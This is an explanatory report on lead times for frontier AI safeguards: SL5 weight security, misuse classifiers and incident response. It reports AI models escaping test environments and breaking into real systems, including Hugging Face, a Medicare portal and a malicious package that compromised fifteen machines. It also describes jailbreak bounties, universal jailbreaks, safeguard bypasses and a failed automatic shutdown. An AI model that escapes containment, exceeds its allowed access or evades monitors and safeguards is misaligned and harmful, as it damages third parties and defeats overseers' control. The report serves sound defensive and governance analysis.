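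The weights, and every computer connected to them, must be in rooms that meet the rules American intelligence agencies use for highly secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, usually without windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Shielding keeps radio signals from escaping. The racks that hold the most sensitive machines need their own shielding, which cuts a signal's power to a ten-billionth. This is hard to add to a finished data centre, so the developer should plan for it before construction and, ideally, before choosing a site.

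Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a staged US government programme for these buildings, lasting two to three years. The government would first study whether existing sites could be converted, then build small pilot facilities, and then help build full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, suggests that the pilot facilities could also be used in an emergency to house a model found to be dangerous after training. That would shorten the time the weights were exposed, although someone could already have stolen them while the model was training elsewhere.

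The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, the weights stay in smaller enclaves, each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. Large transfers between enclaves go on encrypted disks. A company can easily cut the connection, but it first has to learn to work without it. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. A developer that trains one model across several data centres would have to change how it trains. Thiergart and colleagues offer only a speculative solution, in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical disks. Nobody outside the network could use a model running on it, so the developer couldn't sell access to that model.

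Chips are the hardest part to speed up. An AI chip normally receives its data through an ordinary computer, called the host, and an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the weights as they pass through it. The draft standard calls for chips that receive the weights in encrypted form, decrypt them only internally, block the host's access to their memory and run only signed code. Current chips only partly meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on the host's processor, and commercial chips' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

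These features take years to develop and must be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished plans to the factory. Most AI developers buy their chips, so they must first persuade a supplier to spend design time on features that other customers may not want. A developer that asks too late will have to wait for the next generation of chips, then for the factory to make them and for a data centre to install them, and offering more money at that stage won't shorten the wait much.

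A developer might get round this by limiting its existing chips to fixed bundles of operations, after checking that the bundles can't leak data, either alone or in combination. It wouldn't need the supplier's help, but its software would probably become more complicated.

Staff vetting is slow because it may depend on the government. The draft divides staff into five tiers by how much access they have to the weights and other critical systems. Everyone fills in a long form modelled on the one for American security clearances. For the top two tiers, the company also interviews the employee and people who can vouch for them. Only top-tier staff may enter the shielded areas unescorted, and they must go in pairs. The company repeats their checks every 13 months. But a private employer can't see everything a government can, and the laws of some states, including California and Illinois, may limit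 how closely it can monitor employees. To vet people properly, the company may need a classified government contract or a new law, and it can't schedule either.

Ordinary government clearances wouldn't solve the problem. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called the process too slow for the AI industry, which also relies heavily on technical staff who aren't American citizens.

### Building the option and switching it on

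The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives three to six months for activation. The longer lead time is for putting shielded buildings, suitable chips and a vetting programme in place. Activation then involves moving the weights into the enclaves, cutting off outside networks and restricting access to vetted staff.

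A developer that had already done the slow work could reach SL5 within about six months of deciding to, but without that preparation it might still be looking for a building site by then.

Building the option costs a lot of money but mostly leaves researchers alone, while activating it changes how they work every day. Nevo argues that building the option therefore doesn't in itself slow AI progress, which makes it easier for people who doubt that SL5 will ever be necessary to support it. This is mostly right, though the option needs upkeep because staff leave, checks expire, and developers regularly replace their chips. A company that built everything in 2028 and then stopped paying for it might need more than six months to activate it in 2030.

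Six months is still a long time when the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles in less than five months, by AISI's recent estimate. Activation can't recover anything already stolen, so a developer has to decide to activate at least six months before the weights become worth a state's full effort to steal.

The target date looks late. In May 2025 Thiergart, who leads the task force, said the aim was three years or ideally less, but thought the work needed to happen in one to two. Ten months later the target was 2028 or 2029. The draft standard's main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both schedules hold, the protection will be ready at about the same time as the automated researchers, or a year later.

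### Objections to SL5

SL5 may be beyond any private company. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough, and some of the best encryption equipment is available only to governments and their contractors. Their draft has a company's own security staff certify its buildings, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure what such a certificate would be worth. Nevo proposes that the government own the secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies. This would bring in the powers and expertise that companies lack, but the lead time would then include winning a budget and getting several agencies to cooperate.

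Nevo also doubts that companies would do enough on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

SL5 would also slow research down. Intelligence agencies tell each person only what they need to know, and Thiergart thinks that doing this as strictly at an AI company would reduce productivity too much. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Waiting to activate SL5 postpones the slowdown, but a company would then face it just as its models were becoming most useful for research, and would be tempted to put off the decision.

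SL5 may not work against a determined state. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Some of its experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable attackers, while others thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone. There is little evidence to settle this because the best operations stay secret. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military teams attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins, to give companies at least some data on their defenses.

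SL5 could be worthwhile even if some attackers could still breach it. RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely mount their biggest operations, so making a theft much more expensive should prevent some attempts. Reaching SL5 still wouldn't justify treating the weights as safe.

### Where developers stood in late 2026

Developers don't publish where they stand on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to estimate. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards a solid SL3, that a few might have been starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

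Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind at the time planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have done more than it promised.

Most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns Anthropic, and much of it concerns mistakes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

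*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two more lapses from the same spring. Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview too early because it had misconfigured a publishing system, and it accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all activity on its sensitive computing clusters.

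None of these lapses shows that a thief could have copied the weights, which are better protected than an access key. But the contractors got into one of the company's most restricted models with far fewer resources than a crime syndicate has, let alone a state.

Leading developers were probably around SL3 in late 2026, perhaps with a few SL4 measures in place. SL5 still consisted of draft standards and prototypes. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without a change of course, AI will be automating much of AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

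## How long it takes to build misuse classifiers

Anthropic put its first strong misuse classifier into public use in May 2025, more than nine months after it began inviting outsiders to attack a prototype. Later classifiers took a few months, and Anthropic expects to patch a known vulnerability in days or weeks. Retraining a classifier takes less than an hour. Most of the time is spent testing whether the classifier stops determined attackers and how often it blocks harmless requests.

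Nearly all the evidence on timing comes from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to have published no comparable history of their own classifiers, and may have built them faster or slower.

### Deciding what to block

Building a misuse classifier begins with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the AI model and what help they would need from it. For biological weapons, Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and a wider group of experts that the Frontier Model Forum convened. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concludes that a novice would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

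Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past a system's safeguards on most questions in a field. A trick that works on only one question is much less useful to a novice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project. If the project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6^10) of getting a detailed answer at every step. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the chances are no longer independent.

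The developer then writes down what the classifier should block and allow. Anthropic calls this document a constitution. It covers prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but could also help an attacker. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A classifier trained without a list of harmless uses tends to block anything related to the subject.

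More computing power does little to speed up either step. The developer needs people who understand how weapons are made, and few of them work at AI companies.

### Training the classifier

Language models write most of the training examples. A version of Claude without the usual refusals produces questions and answers for every category in the rules. Software then translates and rephrases them, and a model turns some into simulated attacks. Contractors supply ordinary questions to train the classifier on harmless use as well.

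Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears. After each token, the second one estimates

p(the full answer will be harmful | the first k tokens)

and the system cuts the answer off if this probability passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but interrupts more harmless ones. The team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. On one set of ordinary conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the share refused.

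The time it takes to build a misuse classifier is easy to shorten. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier. In one of Anthropic's tests, making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though getting it into the product could take days.

### Testing it with attackers and real users

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards for finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered them up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on it over two months (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none of them got detailed answers to all ten test questions.

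One person briefly seemed to have done so, but the fault was in the product, which had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier flagged the answer. A good classifier can fail if engineers connect it badly, so the connection needs its own testing.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A first version existed in 2024, but it refused too many requests to be usable in a commercial product.

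To reduce false alarms, the team greatly expanded the list of harmless uses, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. It also switched to a smaller model to save computing power. The improved version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and made Claude 23.7 per cent more expensive to run. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. These figures cover only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same method to its original, broader rules, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74 per cent.

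On a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1.74 per cent would wrongly block 174,000 of them, and a rate of 0.38 per cent would still block 38,000. Synthetic examples can't fully predict these errors because customers ask things that nobody thought to include. A developer can measure the errors by running a new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, but if the model is also new, there is no traffic yet.

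Outside testing is easier to shorten, but only up to a point. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the research, describes a public challenge that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. In that week, 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it, not much less than the earlier bounty drew in two months. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, so a test that ended then would have found no complete break. Four participants got past all eight on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

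Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Adding attackers makes it more likely that one of them is pursuing a good idea, but someone still has to spend the hours developing it. A serious test seems to need at least about a week of full-time work, and more if the system is harder to break.

### From prototype to product

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Anthropic announces the bounty for universal jailbreaks |
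| January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues publish the method and the improved version |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | The public attacks a version that covers chemical weapons |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 3.7 without ASL-3 safeguards, then decides to have them ready for its next leading model |
| May 2025 | Invited attackers test the ASL-3 classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 until 18 May |
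| 22 May 2025 | The classifiers go live with Claude Opus 4 |

The lead time was about three months measured from the decision after Sonnet 3.7, and nine and a half months measured from the August 2024 bounty. The full lead time is longer still, because the team was already working on the prototype before the bounty. By the time of the decision, the research was done, but the team still had to write the right rules, test the result and connect it to the product.

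The three-month figure is therefore a poor guide for a company that starts without a working method. Anthropic deliberately started before it knew whether Opus 4 needed the classifiers, and said at the launch that this had let it develop, test and refine them in advance.

The 2024 prototype covered all four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers that went live covered only biological weapons. Anthropic said it was considering whether to add others. A narrow classifier needs fewer rules and causes fewer false alarms, so narrowing the scope is one way to meet a deadline.

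Before the launch, Anthropic tried about 10,000 attacks based on known jailbreaks and 25 harmful biology questions, and the system blocked 99.7 per cent of them. It also blocked every request from an internal trial in which people had planned a biological attack. Both tests used attacks the company already knew about. Anthropic warned that the classifiers in the product might be less robust than those that outsiders had spent thousands of hours attacking, because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

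Anthropic's final pre-launch bug bounty ended only four days before Opus 4 came out, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). That left little time to fix any serious problems. Anthropic moved the participants straight on to attacking Opus 4, so testing continued after the release. It offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

### Making it cheaper

Anthropic spent much of the next seven months reducing the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions, counting a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

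| Version | Model it guarded | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
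| First check inside the model itself | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The biggest saving came from checking most conversations with only a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. In the last version, the probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5 per cent to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

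OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first stage as a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology. Anthropic's first stage is narrower and looks for attempts to get dangerous help.

The cost clearly fell, but it is less certain that security improved. At the first version's rate, testers would have been expected to find 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they found one. If the attempts were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or fewer. The test questions and rewards also changed between versions.

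False alarms fell less than Anthropic suggests in its summary. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the rate was already 0.073 per cent in the version used with Sonnet 3.7. The 0.38 per cent figure came from a sample of only 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant.

A clean test result also depends on who did the testing. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, attacked prototypes before February 2025. It also tested later versions, as did its American counterpart, CAISI, and the research group FAR.AI. The counts in the table come from Anthropic's own testing programmes.

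### A second build for hacking

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The release came nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about fifteen weeks after its staff began using that model. At launch, Anthropic said it had built the safeguards over "the past few months". Two to four months is a fair estimate for this second build, though earlier models already had some protection against cyber misuse.

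The work went faster partly because Anthropic added people. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem. Only a company that already employs people with the right skills can do this.

Anthropic hasn't said how much of the biology work it reused. The methods for generating examples and training on them should have carried over, along with the software that connects classifiers to products and the arrangements with outside testers. A probe reads the internal activity of one model, so each new model needs its own, but training a probe takes little compute. The threat model, the rules and the test questions would have to be new.

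The harmless traffic is also different. Relatively few people ask a chatbot about pathogens, so an imprecise biology classifier annoys a small group. But programming is one of the main uses of these models, and a lot of ordinary programming involves looking for bugs. Telling harmless requests from harmful ones took the longest to get right in the first build, and that work probably transferred least.

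Anthropic met its release date by accepting more false alarms. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were very probably harmless, with a bigger safety margin than at any earlier launch. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports early company data showing that up to 5 per cent of sessions were interrupted. The figure for the biology system on Sonnet 4.5 was 0.05 per cent of queries. A session contains many queries, and some of the blocks were correct, but the difference is still very large. Anthropic sent blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, which made false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Fortune that the company wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could and improve the safeguards afterwards.

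### Blocking a whole subject to save time

The first version of a classifier may not be adequate for a more capable model. Anthropic had run a biology classifier for a year when it launched Fable 5, yet it blocked almost all biology questions on the new model. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some biological tasks, so the old boundary between permitted and forbidden requests was out of date, and requests that had been safe for a weaker model to answer might no longer be.

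Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". The company instead released the model first, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from internal and external experts. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. It released the new version on 7 August, 59 days after launch, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent.

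Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, while users waited for a better classifier, the over-blocking had become a running joke and some sessions had stopped partway through a task. Within two months, the classifier was adequate for someone asking about a blood test, but still not for a professional biologist, because the new version sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

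A developer that runs out of time can block the whole subject and refine the classifier later. The delay then mostly affects legitimate users, whose harmless requests are refused, while the public keeps most of the protection. Weight security has no similar shortcut except not keeping the model. But blocking more topics doesn't make a classifier hard to fool, so the developer still needs a robust method before it can use this shortcut.

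### Patching known holes

When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and then retrains the classifier on them. To test this method, it trained on the older half of about 16,000 prompts from its earlier bounty and tested on the newer half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. But on one set of difficult biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent.

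In its 2025 plan, Anthropic aimed to patch jailbreaks within days to weeks, depending on how serious they were. It thought adjusting a classifier would often take 1 to 10 days. An attack that exposed a basic weakness might need a new kind of defence, which could take weeks to months.

Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak stays available for five days, a new one could appear every 25 to 50 days within that limit. That rate may be tolerable for biological weapons if Anthropic is right that a novice needs help for weeks. But an attacker who could get a complete plan in one afternoon wouldn't need the jailbreak to last, and Anthropic says it isn't sure how likely that is.

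Patching within days gives less protection against hacking. Mythos Preview could complete AISI's simulated network attacks in a single attempt, so a hacker might need the jailbreak for only a few hours. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying a fix as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

### The repair of Fable 5

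The best-known repair to a model's safeguards so far took less than three weeks. Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for everyone.

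Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. The engineering may have taken much less time, since Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

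The 99 per cent figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and attackers may find others. The hole also seems to have been minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how long a serious hole would take to close.

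The episode showed how much trouble a minor flaw in a safeguard can cause when nobody agrees on what counts as serious. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

As with the biology patch, false alarms increased. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the restored model flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

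### Can a classifier tell defence from attack?

Security researchers were already unhappy before the repair. According to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, they complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters. Some thought this made the model unusable for them.

Their complaint points to a problem that more training may not solve. Someone who wants to fix a program and someone who wants to break into it can both ask the model, in the same words, to find the program's flaws. They differ in what they do with the answer, which the classifier can't see. If more training can't solve this, the developer might never build an adequate cyber classifier for this group, however early it starts.

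The critics are right about requests like this one, and Anthropic largely concedes the point. It deliberately blocks ambiguous requests, including requests to find vulnerabilities, and accepts that many come from defenders. But some requests are clearer. Asking for several exploits chained into a working attack goes well beyond what most defenders need, and a classifier can learn to spot that. Better training can also help it block fewer ordinary programming requests by mistake.

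For requests in the middle, the developer has to know who is asking. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to selected organisations for defensive work, and since 2025 it has exempted some vetted customers from its biology classifiers. Staff check by hand that each organisation is legitimate, follows the usage rules and has reasonable security. These checks take time for every new customer, and people can still get access without authorisation, as the contractors who reached Mythos Preview did.

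## How long it takes to build incident response

After AI models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built new monitoring and wrote stricter rules within about six weeks. Noticing the break-ins often took much longer, and one Anthropic incident went undiscovered for about seven months. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into a government website. A developer can do much of the repair work after an incident, but it can't search logs it never kept, and if it hasn't tested its off switch, it may find out during an emergency that the switch doesn't work.

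### What has to be in place

Incident response depends first on logs. An AI agent leaves a transcript of its reasoning and actions, and a developer that deletes the transcript may never find out what the agent did. Keeping every transcript takes up storage and reduces customers' privacy. In 2025 Anthropic described its after-the-fact checks on harmful use as "subject to retention and privacy constraints".

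Someone then has to recognise an attack in the logs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged system similar to Anthropic's later misuse classifiers. Its probes check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which alert staff. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers, and the developer has to pay for it every day, even when there are no incidents.

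Threat intelligence is information about attackers that a developer gathers outside its own systems. Anthropic runs jailbreak bounties and also works with specialist vendors who monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A developer can buy this monitoring fairly quickly, but it won't reveal attackers who keep their jailbreaks private.

Each step of a response relies on something the developer should have arranged earlier:

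| Step | What the developer does | What it needs beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Notices that something is wrong | Complete logs, monitors, staff on call |
| Containment | Stops the model and cuts off its access | A tested off switch, and someone with authority to use it |
| Investigation | Works out what happened and who was affected | Logs going back months, tools to search them |
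| Notification | Tells victims and authorities | Named contacts, rules on whom to tell and when |
| Repair | Fixes the cause and restarts work | Engineers who can drop what they are doing |

OpenAI's written plan for incident response is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the company uses a standard procedure for sorting, investigating and reporting incidents. OpenAI formally reviews the framework at least once every 12 months, which is a long interval given how fast models are getting better at hacking.

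### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

The best-documented response is Anthropic's, and its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Prompted by this, Anthropic decided to check whether its own models had done anything similar.

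**Detection.** Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model that was supposed to break into a fictional target attacked a real organisation instead. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the attack.

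Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of them after the tests. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time.

The July search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A developer that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would have missed the January incident.

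To contain the incident, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review. This was easy because the tests were its own and stopping them cut off no customers. But the attacks had already finished, so it was too late to limit the damage.

Working out why the models behaved as they did took far longer. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had been reckless and too ready to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong early claims, and that it had made them partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

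Anthropic also wanted an independent investigation and was talking to METR by 30 July. A month later, it was still planning the review. It has since signed an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks of access to the transcripts and staff. The two could have agreed on most of those terms before anything went wrong.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. On 30 July it was still trying to reach one of them.

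Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company had made by 31 August, 39 days after the review began. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to check that each environment is sealed, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor every run. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still paused at the end of August.

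Anthropic later tested the new monitors on the old incidents. Those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but a new monitor that reviews actions afterwards would still have missed the most worrying case.

Anthropic had already been strengthening its security for months. In April it made security a company-wide priority and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, an impressive number to move in a few months. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran, so the company did not see that its models were breaking into real systems during evaluations.

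### Stopping a model

OpenAI rewrote its procedures after the Hugging Face break-in. Under rules it published on 18 August, monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the model. By early September, Fortune (2026) had reported that the pause would be automatic and that Anthropic had built a similar tool.

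The system faced a real emergency on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Staff were also confused about whether to halt the run, according to 罗's Beijing News commentary *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (2026).

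Under the August rules, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes, but it took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. The sophisticated part, recognising suspicious behaviour among a huge number of training runs, worked well that day. The failures were in what sounds like the simplest part, stopping the run.

A rehearsal with a fake alert would probably have exposed both problems by showing whether the run stopped and whether the people on call knew what to do. AI developers publish very little about such exercises, so it's hard to say how often they hold them. OpenAI may have run drills that missed the fault.

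OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 9 November, 50 days after the incident, it announced a central system for tracking and stopping models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system is designed to work when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself. The time from failure to replacement was at most 50 days, though OpenAI may have started work before September.

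The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the model, so a faster switch doesn't shorten the time staff spend deciding whether to use it. The person on call needs clear authority to stop the model and assurance that nobody will punish them for interrupting an expensive training run over a false alarm.

Even a response that follows the August rules may be too slow. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The registry hosting the package removed it automatically, long before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

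Stopping a model also doesn't reverse what it has done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Anthropic's live classifier avoids this by checking each action before it runs. A developer that relies on alerts alone will sometimes have to clean up afterwards, and doing that properly takes good logs and someone to call.

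### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had neither a prompt review of its logs nor a direct line to the right people when one of its agents broke into an Australian government website. Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament allow an unusually exact timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
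| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | An internal agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
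| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been informed | 92 |

The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The Australian prime minister still publicly objected to the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems.

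The first 54 days are the easiest to excuse because OpenAI hadn't yet found the breach, which it discovered in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The next 29 days are much harder to defend, because OpenAI then knew of a flaw that let anyone run instructions on a government server without a password. The people able to fix the flaw didn't know about it, so anyone else who discovered it during those weeks could have used it.

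This seems to be partly because OpenAI hadn't thought of such events as security incidents. The company said in a statement reported by SiliconANGLE that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, "largely as a research question". It described such behaviour in research publications. Researchers who study odd behaviour for a paper have no particular reason to notify the owner of an affected website.

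The Australian government lost time as well. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. It then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute. A call to someone who already knew OpenAI's security team could have saved most of those nine days. Setting up such a contact costs very little, but both sides have to do it before an incident.

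By mid-September, OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents of agents misbehaving and had notified dozens of outside parties. It expected the full review to take months more. A notification procedure has to handle many cases at once without making each victim wait for the full review.

### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours.

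Both laws cover only serious incidents and send the reports to state officials. They may not have applied to the Medicare breach, and they wouldn't have required OpenAI to contact Australia. The deadlines are still a useful yardstick for how quickly developers act once they know:

| Interval | Time taken | Within 15 days? | Within 72 hours? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, from finding the July incidents to contacting victims | 3 days | Yes | Borderline |
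| OpenAI, from documenting the Medicare breach to emailing the agency | At least 29 days | No | No |
| OpenAI's target for publishing simple cases | 6 business days (8 to 10 days) | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's target for cases needing a minor investigation | 12 business days (16 to 18 days) | No | No |

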